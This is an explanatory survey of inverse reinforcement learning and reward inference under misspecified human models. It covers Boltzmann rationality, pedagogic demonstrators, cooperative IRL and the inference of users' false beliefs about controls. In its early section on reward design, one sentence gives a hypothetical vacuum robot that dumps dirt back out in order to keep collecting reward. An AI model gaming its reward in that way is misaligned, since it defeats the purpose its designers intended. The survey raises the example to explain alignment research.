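# Reward inference with the wrong model of the human: literal and pedagogic demonstrators, false beliefs and learned biases

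## Why inferring a reward requires a model of the person

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what the person does. The estimate is a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is. A machine, which the literature calls "the robot" whether or not it has a body, then pursues the estimated reward as its own objective. The best-studied version, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), works from demonstrations, such as recordings of someone driving a car. Demonstrations alone do not determine the reward, so the robot also needs a human model, which is an assumption about how likely each action would be under each possible reward, and no human model is exactly right.

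Two overlapping groups at UC Berkeley have done most of the research on what happens when the human model is wrong. One is the InterACT Lab, which the roboticist Anca Dragan founded to study how robots and people interact. The other is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which aims, according to its *About* page, to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Dragan is on CHAI's faculty, as are Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, who both helped develop IRL.

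### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of someone acting step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′|s,a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Steinhardt and Evans's (2017) example of a car, the states are its possible positions and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition function is the car's physics.

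A policy, π(a|s), is a rule for behaving: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. To compare single actions one needs the Q-value, Q(s,a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

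Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in whatever state comes next. A detour to a petrol station has a low immediate reward but may still have the highest Q-value of the available actions.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the inverse problem (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process (MDP). The robot is given the states, the actions and usually the transitions, and has to infer the reward function R from what the person does.

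### Why infer a reward at all

Ng and Russell had two motives for inferring rewards, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to supply a reward function for an artificial agent that must perform well in some domain. The second motive drives most of the work on robots, because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. People can drive or walk far more easily than they can write down what makes driving or walking good. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt, the optimal policy is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even putting a peg in a hole needs a non-trivial reward function when the robot sees only camera pixels.

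A robot that copies the person's policy instead of inferring a reward is tied to the circumstances of the demonstration. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argued that the reward is usually the most succinct and transferable description of a task, since a robot that has it can compute a new policy when the environment changes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan make the same argument in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), noting that the designer often does not know in advance where the robot will have to act.

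This flexibility creates ambiguity, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless; doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. But two rewards can also fit everything the person did equally well and assign different values to states the person never visited, where the robot may end up. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an expert who keeps returning to one state and sometimes moves from it by chance to two others. The expert may value the first state, or may value one of the others and use the first to get there.

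### The Boltzmann model

To choose among rewards, the robot needs to know how the person would behave under each. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard assumptions: the person is optimal, the person is Boltzmann-rational, or the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably (causal entropy). The early work assumed optimality, which fits real people poorly because it gives any mistake a probability of zero.

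The Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality, allows for slips:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all available actions turns the numbers into probabilities. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity all the probability moves to the optimal actions. In between, how often the person picks one action relative to another depends only on the difference in their Q-values. If one action is worth one point more than another, the person picks it about 2.7 times as often when β = 1 and about 148 times as often when β = 5. The causal-entropy assumption leads to the same exponential form, with a "soft" Q-value that accounts for the person's future randomness.

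*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that several groups arrived at the Boltzmann distribution at about the same time and for different reasons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) later derived it by assuming only that a person settles for an expected reward some amount ε below the best possible. The least committal distribution over choices that fits this assumption is the Boltzmann distribution, and a larger ε means a smaller β.

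The Boltzmann model is odd as psychology because it places all of a person's error in the final choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a perfectly Boltzmann person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly. The model is still the default. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from it for robot demonstrations. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it, usually with a fixed β, as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers fit a reward to people's choices between pairs of AI outputs.

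### From actions back to rewards

The Boltzmann model runs from rewards to actions, and the robot has to invert it. Bayes' rule is one way. The robot starts with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward and multiplies it by the probability of every observed action under that reward:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π_i P(a_i | s_i, R)

The resulting posterior is a distribution over rewards, so it represents how uncertain the robot is about the reward. The robot can still act on it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the mean reward under the posterior.

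Maximum likelihood drops the prior and returns only the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. Most large applications use it because it takes less computation. When Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022, Bayesian IRL had worked only in small environments, while methods based on maximum likelihood had worked on simulated robots with continuous controls.

A small example shows how much the inferred reward depends on the model of the person. A person leaves home and can turn left, towards a café, or right, towards a park. The robot considers two possible rewards. Under "coffee", turning left has a Q-value of 1 and turning right 0; under "park", these values are reversed. Based on past experience with the person, the robot assigns a prior of 20% to "coffee" and 80% to "park". The person then turns left.

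The probability of that turn is e^β / (e^β + 1) under "coffee" and 1 / (e^β + 1) under "park". Observing the turn therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "coffee" by e^β, from 1:4 to e^β:4.

| Assumed β | P(left) under "coffee" | P(left) under "park" | Posterior for "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 97% |

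The person, the turn and the prior are the same in every row. A robot that assumes the person is fairly erratic (β = 1) still considers the park more likely. With β = 2 it considers coffee more likely, and with β = 5 it is nearly certain of coffee. If the person wanted the park and turned left by mistake, the robot with β = 5 makes the worst error. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, the likelihood of the true reward after a suboptimal choice falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

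Maximum likelihood would pick "coffee" at any β above zero, but if the size of the reward is also unknown, a wrong β gives a wrong estimate of that size. Suppose the person turns left on 73 mornings out of 100, and the robot must estimate how much better coffee is than the park. The data fix only the product of β and that difference, at about 1. With β = 1 the estimated difference is 1 point, and with β = 5 it is 0.2. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a wrong noise level amounts to a rescaled reward. Since rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged, an error in β alone can be harmless. It does harm when the candidate rewards have fixed sizes, as in the table, or when the person is more reliable in some choices than in others and the robot uses one β for all of them.

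Some errors come from false beliefs rather than noise. Suppose the café has closed for the day, and the robot knows this but the person does not. If the robot assumes the person has full knowledge, it cannot explain the left turn by a wish for coffee, and will look for some other reason to walk that way. Steinhardt and Evans use a nearly identical example, in which IRL infers that the person wanted a walk.

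### Misspecification

A human model is misspecified when it does not match how the person really behaves. Hong and colleagues write π*(a|s;θ) for the true probability that the person takes action a in state s when the reward has parameters θ, and π̃(a|s;θ) for the probability that the robot assumes, so the model is misspecified when π̃ differs from π*. If the robot considers a family of human models, as when it does not fix β, the model is misspecified if none of them matches π*.

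A misspecified model of the person is a different problem from the ambiguity described earlier, in which several rewards fit the behaviour equally well. Watching the person in new situations can reduce ambiguity, but if the model is wrong, further observations may make the robot more confident in a wrong reward.

The 2017 essay by Steinhardt and Evans was an early and influential statement of that worry. Russell and others had proposed IRL as a way for powerful AI systems to learn human values. Steinhardt and Evans were sympathetic to the idea, but described ways a slightly wrong model could lead to wrong conclusions about those values. An observer may be mistaken about which actions are open to a person, and conclude that someone who could not do a thing strongly preferred not to. The observer may also be mistaken about what the person knows, as at the closed café. Long-term plans can cause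 errors too, because much of what people do benefits them only later.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a reward of −1, completing the task has an unknown reward, and finishing earlier is very slightly better. If Alice were rational, she would do the task on the first day or never. Instead she puts it off until the last possible day, as people do with things they care about. Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on her choices with two human models. The first model assumed that she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, inference with this model gave high confidence that the reward for completing the task was too small to justify the work. When she did the task, the estimate only returned to roughly where it had started, because noise could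 now explain the whole sequence of choices. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give disproportionate weight to immediate rewards, whether positive or negative. Inference with this model never gave high confidence to the wrong conclusion.

Prediction accuracy may not expose a bad model of a person, because a model with the wrong goal can predict behaviour better than one with the right goal. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring job for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring jobs predicts the behaviour correctly 99% of the time, and a model that has the goal right but some detail of the plan wrong can easily score lower. They consider the objection that, in real life, how people work would reveal their goal. They reply that in language modelling, models that ignored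 grammatical structure had predicted text better than models built around it. This is one analogy from another field, and it shows that the danger is real but not how common it is.

Even perfect prediction of a person's behaviour would not be enough to infer their reward. Bob, a smoker, would go on smoking in almost any circumstances, even if an effective treatment existed. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour very well, but so does the hypothesis that he is addicted and does not value it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, cite a general proof from 2018 that behaviour alone can never separate a bias from a reward, so some assumption about the person has to come from outside the data. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, therefore warn against replacing the problem of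 specifying the objective with the equally hard problem of specifying a model of the human.

Researchers have since studied six kinds of misspecification:

- Whether the person is teaching: someone who knows that a robot is learning may choose the most informative action over the most rewarding one.
- What the person believes: an action that looks perverse may be sensible given a false idea of its effects.
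- How the person plans: a student who allows two weeks for a paper and misses the deadline did not want to miss it.
- How noisy the person is: the robot's β may be too high or too low.
- Which options the person had: the robot may compare the chosen action with alternatives that the person never considered or could not take.
- Which goals the robot can represent: the person may care about something that appears in none of the candidate rewards.

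## How people demonstrate when they are teaching (2016 to 2018)

The human models described so far assume a person who acts only to earn the reward. Someone demonstrating a task to a learner often also wants to be understood. A cook making dinner alone keeps raw chicken away from the other food and otherwise works as efficiently as possible. The same cook, teaching a beginner, may wash their hands in full view to show that raw meat must not touch anything else. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, used this example to distinguish doing a task from showing it.

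Robotics researchers have their own terms for this distinction. A literal human acts to earn the reward without trying to inform the robot, and a literal robot assumes that the human is literal. A pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach a literal robot the reward. A pedagogic robot, which some papers call pragmatic, assumes that the human is pedagogic.

### A model of showing

Ho and colleagues based their model of the teacher on an observer who does not expect to be taught. This observer infers rewards by the Bayesian method described earlier, assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and starting with equal belief in every candidate reward. After seeing a whole trajectory j (a sequence of states and actions), the observer's belief in a reward R is P_observing(R|j).

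The teacher knows the true reward and anticipates this inference. The more a trajectory would make the observer believe in the true reward, the more likely the teacher is to choose it:

P_showing(j|R) = P_observing(R|j)^α / Σ_j′ P_observing(R|j′)^α

At α = 0, the teacher chooses a trajectory at random. At α = 1, the teacher chooses in proportion to the observer's belief. As α grows, the teacher's choice converges on the most convincing trajectory.

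The formula comes from earlier research on how people teach concepts by example. Someone who draws three even numbers at random from a finite set, with replacement, is as likely to draw 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. The second sequence is much better for teaching the concept "even numbers", because a learner who sees the first will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

The same thing happens with routes. Suppose a person starts at the bottom middle of a grid three cells wide and two high, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. The person can reach X by going left and then up (the outer route) or up and then left (the middle route). Both routes take two steps, but someone heading for Y might also go up first. Ho and colleagues prove that the outer route is better evidence for X, and that a teacher therefore prefers it.

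Some invented numbers show how the preference depends on α. Suppose a literal human who wants X takes each route to X 45% of the time, slips and reaches Y by its middle route 9% of the time, and reaches Y by its outer route 1% of the time. Someone who wants Y is the mirror image. After seeing the outer route to X, the observer's belief in X is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.01), or 98%. After the middle route it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.09), or 83%. A teacher who wants to convey X then behaves as follows:

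| α | Outer route to X | Middle route to X | Either route to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 5 | 69% | 31% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The formula has no term for the burden a trajectory places on the teacher. Ho and colleagues exclude only trajectories that are very long, or that a literal human would hardly ever produce under any candidate reward. The model therefore predicts odd behaviour when extra steps carry little penalty, such as stepping back to repeat a move that clearly indicates one goal.

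### What people did when they taught

The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 59. On each round, the experimenters told participants where the reward was. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group's bonus depended on the performance of a partner who would see their moves but did not know where the reward was.

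For two of the goals, one way of entering the goal cell pointed to it more clearly than the other. Ho and colleagues counted these clearer entries, from 0 to 3 for each goal. Participants who were teaching averaged 1.82, and those who were only doing the task averaged 1.05. The teaching group took the clearer path more often even though simply arriving would have revealed the goal. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but teaching participants changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for the other group. Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to signal that they were now heading straight for the goal, a kind of signal the model did not include.

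In the second experiment, the participants had something less obvious to teach. They moved a circle across a grid of coloured tiles to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always harmless. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which made eight possible reward functions. The 58 participants, 29 in each group, practised with all eight and then played one round with each. The experimenters told everyone which colours were safe. They also told the teaching group that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the teacher's bonus.

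The participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching went out of their way to step on safe colours:

- They visited a wider mix of colours. The entropy of their colour visits, a measure of variety, averaged 0.50, against 0.39 for the other group.
- Once on a coloured tile, they tended to stay on coloured tiles, which made up 87% of their later visits, against 82%.
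- They looped. They returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, against 0.10.

Carelessness alone does not explain the loops. Ho and colleagues fitted both a literal model and the showing model to each group, and the showing model described the teaching group better even when the literal model was allowed any amount of noise. These demonstrations became a standard data set, and Milli and Dragan later reused them to test robots.

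Players in this task lost no points by walking back and forth over safe tiles, and the two groups won equally many points, so the experiment could not show whether people will give up reward to teach. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) tested this in its second task, where players lost one point for each step and ten for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry the player over the next tile, and did so three-quarters of the time in some rounds and one-quarter in others. Participants who had to show a partner which kind of round it was jumped 0.71 times more per round than those who were only playing, and more of their jumps risked a landing on red. A correct answer from the partner was worth 50 points, which gave them a reason to take these risks. An observer can infer from a risky jump that the player expects it to work, but only by considering why anyone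 would take the risk.

### Whether learners benefit

The showing model assumes an observer who does not expect to be taught, and the 2016 paper tested such an observer. Ho and colleagues gave the tile demonstrations to a standard maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm, which interprets demonstrations literally, assuming that people are just doing the task. It recovered the true rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it, even though showing violates its assumption.

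People also benefit from demonstrations meant to teach. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed all 464 tile demonstrations (58 people, eight rounds each) to new participants, who each watched one and judged which colours were safe. The researchers told some of these observers that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the safe colours. They told the rest nothing of the kind, and varied this instruction independently of whether the demonstrator had really been teaching.

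Observers in these experiments benefited mostly from what the demonstrator did rather than from what they expected. Seeing a demonstration from someone who had been teaching multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5, while being told that the demonstrator was teaching multiplied them by only 1.14. The two effects did not interact detectably, so there was no sign that the instruction harmed observers when it was false. In the jumper task, real teaching more than doubled the odds, and the instruction made no difference.

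The 2018 paper also repaired the model's neglect of cost. Its teacher plans to maximise a modified reward at each step:

r′ = r + κ [b_after(R) − b_before(R)]

Here r is the ordinary reward, the bracketed term is the increase in the observer's belief in the true reward, and κ sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. At κ = 0 the model reduces to the literal human. When Ho and colleagues fitted the model to the tile data, adding the teaching motive significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight reward functions in the teaching group and for only one in the other group.

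### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The participants in these experiments taught because someone had asked them to. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave a reason a person might teach a robot without being asked. They objected that standard IRL treats the robot as a passive observer of an expert. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee, because a good teacher would also point out where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate.

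Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) replaces the observer and the expert with two players in a game, a robot and a human. The game is a Markov decision process in which the next state and the reward depend on both players' actions. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) also depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Both players receive this reward, but only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and can learn more from what the human does. The human has an incentive to teach, even though the rules don't require it, because a robot that knows θ will earn more reward for both of them.

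An example with office supplies shows that an expert's best move may not be the best move in this game. The human acts once, making two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then acts once, making 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

An expert working alone makes two of whichever item is worth more, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the human makes two staples, the robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90, which are worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 on their own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

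The same arithmetic gives the point at which signalling stops being worthwhile. Staples from both players are worth 92(1 − θ) in total and the mixed choice is worth 51, so the two are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that in some games, when the robot expects an expert, the human does best by not acting like one.

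Based on the theorem, they warned that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, and so to violate the robot's assumptions. In this example the violation is harmless. The literal robot, which expects an expert, responds to each of the human's three moves exactly as a robot that expects a teacher would, so it gets the full benefit of being taught.

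Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a larger task, in which a human steers a robot around a grid for a while and the robot then has to act alone from a random position. The simulated expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The simulated teacher visited both good areas, because it chose a path that traded off its own reward against how closely its mix of features (here, nearness to certain landmarks) matched what the robot would expect to see under the true reward. Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot lost less reward after the teacher's demonstration than after the expert's, although it ran ordinary IRL in both cases. It learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while many different rewards explain the same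 path if the robot expects perfect behaviour.

The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would learn. People usually don't, even when they want to teach, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that their analysis might help in training them. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) studied the effect of training 20 novices to teach robots that learn a policy directly instead of inferring a reward. Robots that learned from trained demonstrators had a success rate at moving blocks that was, on average, 63 percentage points higher than that of robots that learned from untrained ones.

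### Robots that expect to be taught

If people teach, a robot might learn faster by taking that into account. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out how a robot could do so in a CIRL game. Their human is Boltzmann-rational, but the Q-value now depends on the robot's current belief b about θ as well as on the state and both actions:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

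The human therefore favours actions that will leave the robot well informed, to the extent that this will make the robot more useful. The robot interprets the human's actions with Bayes' rule, using the same formula as the likelihood. This is circular, because Q and the robot's interpretation of the action depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues resolve the circularity by working backwards from the end of the task and finding, at each step, a human policy and a robot interpretation that are consistent with each other.

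The test took place in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, the human wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot believes the human wants salad, which does contain it. On the second turn, the human waits. A pedagogic robot reasons that a person who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same wait but fails to work out what the human wants.

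With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time and the literal pair 46%. A perfectly rational human raised these figures to 100% and 71%, and a very noisy one (β = 1) lowered them to 29% and 24%. Both the human and the robot differ between the pairs, so these comparisons don't show how much of the benefit comes from the human teaching and how much from the robot expecting it. The simulated humans also chose their actions using the same formula that the pedagogic robot used to interpret them.

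Fisac and colleagues point out another difficulty: more than one convention can be self-consistent. If a person has a red and a blue button for requesting a red or a blue object, pressing the red button to request the blue object works as long as the robot interprets it that way. A real person and a real robot would have to arrive at the same convention.

Solving CIRL games also took a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown how to turn a CIRL game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. But the planner has to consider every possible rule for the human, where a rule assigns an action to each value of θ. With two ingredients the human has three actions, counting waiting, so even six recipes give 3^6 = 729 rules.

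Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this search. They noticed that the human knows everything relevant, including θ. Once the planner has fixed a plan σ for the robot, which specifies an action now and a new plan after each possible human action, it can compute the human's Q-values directly. The value of the robot's plan is then

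V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_a P_H(a | Q_H) Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a, a_R) V_σ(a)(s′)

where s includes the human's goal, a is the human's action, P_H is any rule that turns the human's Q-values into choice probabilities, and σ(a) is the robot's plan after a. The human no longer has to be perfectly rational, or even Boltzmann-rational. With three recipes, the time to find an exact solution fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory and the new one finished in under half a second.

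In the solutions, the human taught the robot without having been programmed to do so. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, the only ingredient not in the sandwich, while one who wants the sandwich does nothing on the first turn. Waiting would waste time if the human were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that the human doesn't want soup. The pedagogic pair always made the right dish, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

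Malik and colleagues also paired robots with humans who did not match their expectations. The results, as the percentage of games that ended with the right dish, separate the two partners' contributions:

| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational literal human | Robot expects a noisy literal human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
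| Teaches, rational | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Teaches, noisy | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Literal, rational | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Literal, noisy | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

Averaged over the whole table, the success rate rises from 55% to 93% when the human teaches, but only from 71% to 77% when the robot expects teaching. The smaller gain comes entirely from the low success rates in the last column. The robot that expected a rational literal human did as well with teachers as the robots designed for them. The results support Malik and colleagues' conclusion that teaching by the human is important, but the case for a robot that expects teaching is much weaker.

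Their only evidence from real people was a pilot study, which they called "very preliminary", with 12 participants aged 18 to 25, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant cooked with both kinds of robot on a screen. The pedagogic robot did clearly better with five possible recipes, but both robots did about equally well with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pedagogic robot. But the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that did not, so the study could not test what happens when a person does not know what the robot expects. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both.

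*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) continues the work on pedagogic robots. It describes a class of games in which a single round of mutual anticipation gives the optimal solution. In its example, a human and a robot each add one block to a small tower. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A human who wants B can start in either place, so when a literal robot sees the human put a block at the side, it at most doubles its odds on A. If its initial belief in A was below one third, it will build B whatever the human does. A pedagogic robot that sees the same move reasons that someone who wanted B would have started on top, so it concludes that the human wants A, and the human loses nothing by following this convention.

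Lazarski and Fisac argue that such a robot is easier for its user to steer, even if its model of the user is inaccurate. That holds for a user who knows the convention, but a literal human who wants B and happens to start at the side will get A. Lazarski and Fisac's tests, like the earlier ones, used simulated humans.

In 2018 the argument for pedagogic robots looked simpler. Experiments had shown that people change their behaviour when they teach, CIRL had given a reason for doing so, and in simulation a human who taught almost always succeeded when paired with a robot that expected teaching. Milli and Dragan describe the three Berkeley papers as pointing towards more pedagogic robots, since in theory each further level at which the human and robot anticipate each other can only help them. These papers left in place the belief that a robot learning from a person should expect to be taught.

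## Demonstrators with mistaken beliefs about how the world responds (from 2018)

A person who knows what they want can still press the wrong button because they are mistaken about what it does. Suppose a user wants to steer a cart to the left-hand of two goals. The controls work normally, but the user believes that left and right are swapped, so they try to press "right" and succeed 90% of the time. A robot is given this 90% figure, starts with equal probability on each goal, and assumes that the user understands the controls. After one press of "right", the robot assigns 90% probability to the wrong goal. After two, that probability rises to 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or 98.8%, so more data makes the robot's error worse.

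A robot that assumes a noisier user still moves toward the wrong goal, but more slowly. If it assumes that the user presses the intended button 60% of the time, it assigns the wrong goal a probability of 60% after one press and 69% after two. A robot that accounted for the false belief would assign the correct goal a probability of 98.8% after the same two presses.

A robot can consider a false belief possible and still learn nothing about the user's goal. If it gives even odds to the user understanding the controls correctly or believing they are swapped, a press of "right" is as likely from a confused user who wants the left goal as from a well-informed user who wants the right one. This is a simple case of a general result proved in 2018, that behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a reward. But if someone first asks the user to go to the left goal and the user presses "right" twice,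 the robot can put 98.8% probability on the user believing the controls are swapped. When the user later presses "right" once on the way to an unknown goal, the robot puts 89% on the left one.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) turned this idea into a general method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* They first use tasks with known rewards to estimate a person's internal dynamics, meaning what the person believes their actions will do. They then use the estimate to interpret the person's behaviour on new tasks.

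### Inferring beliefs from actions

The human model is the causal-entropy version of the Boltzmann model, with the rationality coefficient absorbed into the size of the reward:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_a′ exp Q(s,a′)

Q(s,a) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

The second line is the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the ordinary Bellman equation's maximum over the next actions with a smoothed maximum, V. Standard IRL sets T to the real transition function and searches for the reward R, whereas Reddy and colleagues fix R and search for T, which now stands for the person's internal dynamics.

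The dynamics a person believes in can't be learned in the usual way, by fitting a model to recorded transitions so that it predicts the next state from the current state and action. The relevant next state is the one the person expected, which nobody observed. That expectation affects the data only through the person's choice of action.

The algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, therefore uses the Q-values as a link between beliefs and actions. Each training task i has its own reward R_i and its own Q-function Q_i, while all tasks share one T. The soft Bellman error measures how far a Q-function is from the values that a person with beliefs T would compute:

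δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) [R_i(s,a,s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

The algorithm looks for the Q-functions and the T that make the observed actions most likely, subject to δ_i(s,a) = 0 for every task, state and action. Without this constraint, each Q_i could be any set of numbers that fits the actions, and the fit would provide no information about T.

Solving the constrained problem exactly is hard, so Reddy and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise

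Σ_i Σ_(s,a) −log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ_i Σ_s Σ_a δ_i(s,a)²

where the first sum runs over the demonstrated actions and ρ sets the cost of violating the soft Bellman equation. In a continuous world the penalty would run over infinitely many states, so they compute it only at states that a randomly acting policy visits. They also assume there that the person expects a single definite outcome from each action.

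The method can in principle also run when the training rewards are unknown, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

A single known task is not enough either. If the person always heads for the same target, a model in which their actions lead straight to that target can account for whatever they do, but it is useless for any other task. Such a model can't account for their actions when they have several targets, because the same button in the same place can't lead straight to all of them.

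A second safeguard is the action-intent prior, which limits how strange the person's beliefs can be:

T(s′|s,a) = Σ_a_int T_real(s′|s,a_int) f(a_int|s,a)

Here f(a_int|s,a) is the probability that a person who takes action a in state s means to produce the effect of action a_int. For the user with the cart, f assigns "left" to the "right" button. The person may be wrong about which action does what, but can expect only outcomes that some available action could produce. The model therefore covers mislabelled controls, but not mistakes such as expecting a heavy object to stop instantly when no available action would make it do so.

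### Two uses for the estimated beliefs

The first use of the estimate of T is reward inference. The robot can run ordinary causal-entropy IRL on a new task, modeling the human with the estimated internal dynamics instead of the real ones. It still uses the real dynamics to plan its own actions.

The second is assistance, which Reddy and colleagues call internal-to-real dynamics transfer. When the person takes action a_h, the system works out where they expected to end up, and then executes the action that will come closest to taking them there:

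a = argmin_a D_KL( T(·|s,a_h) ‖ T_real(·|s,a) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the user with the cart presses "right", the system moves the cart left. It infers only the next state the user is aiming for, so it doesn't need the user's reward.

### Tests on simulated users

The first tests used a seven-by-seven grid in which any cell could be the target, giving 49 possible tasks. Reddy and colleagues simulated two kinds of confused user. One mixed up the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, and the other mixed them up differently in different cells. The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. Its estimates became more accurate with more training tasks, and were better for the first user than for the second. The action-intent prior also helped with the first user, but had varying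 effects with the second.

For reward inference, they used the first kind of user and measured how much true reward a policy collected when it optimised the inferred reward. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user understood the buttons, failed to learn the reward. IRL with the estimated beliefs recovered it accurately. A third method, which estimated the reward and the beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

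A NeurIPS reviewer of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) called its comparison with standard IRL rather unfair because the two methods make such different assumptions, and asked for a comparison with joint estimation. The published paper includes one, but the two-stage method still has the advantage of demonstrations with known rewards. The result is therefore stronger evidence for collecting such demonstrations than for choosing one algorithm over another.

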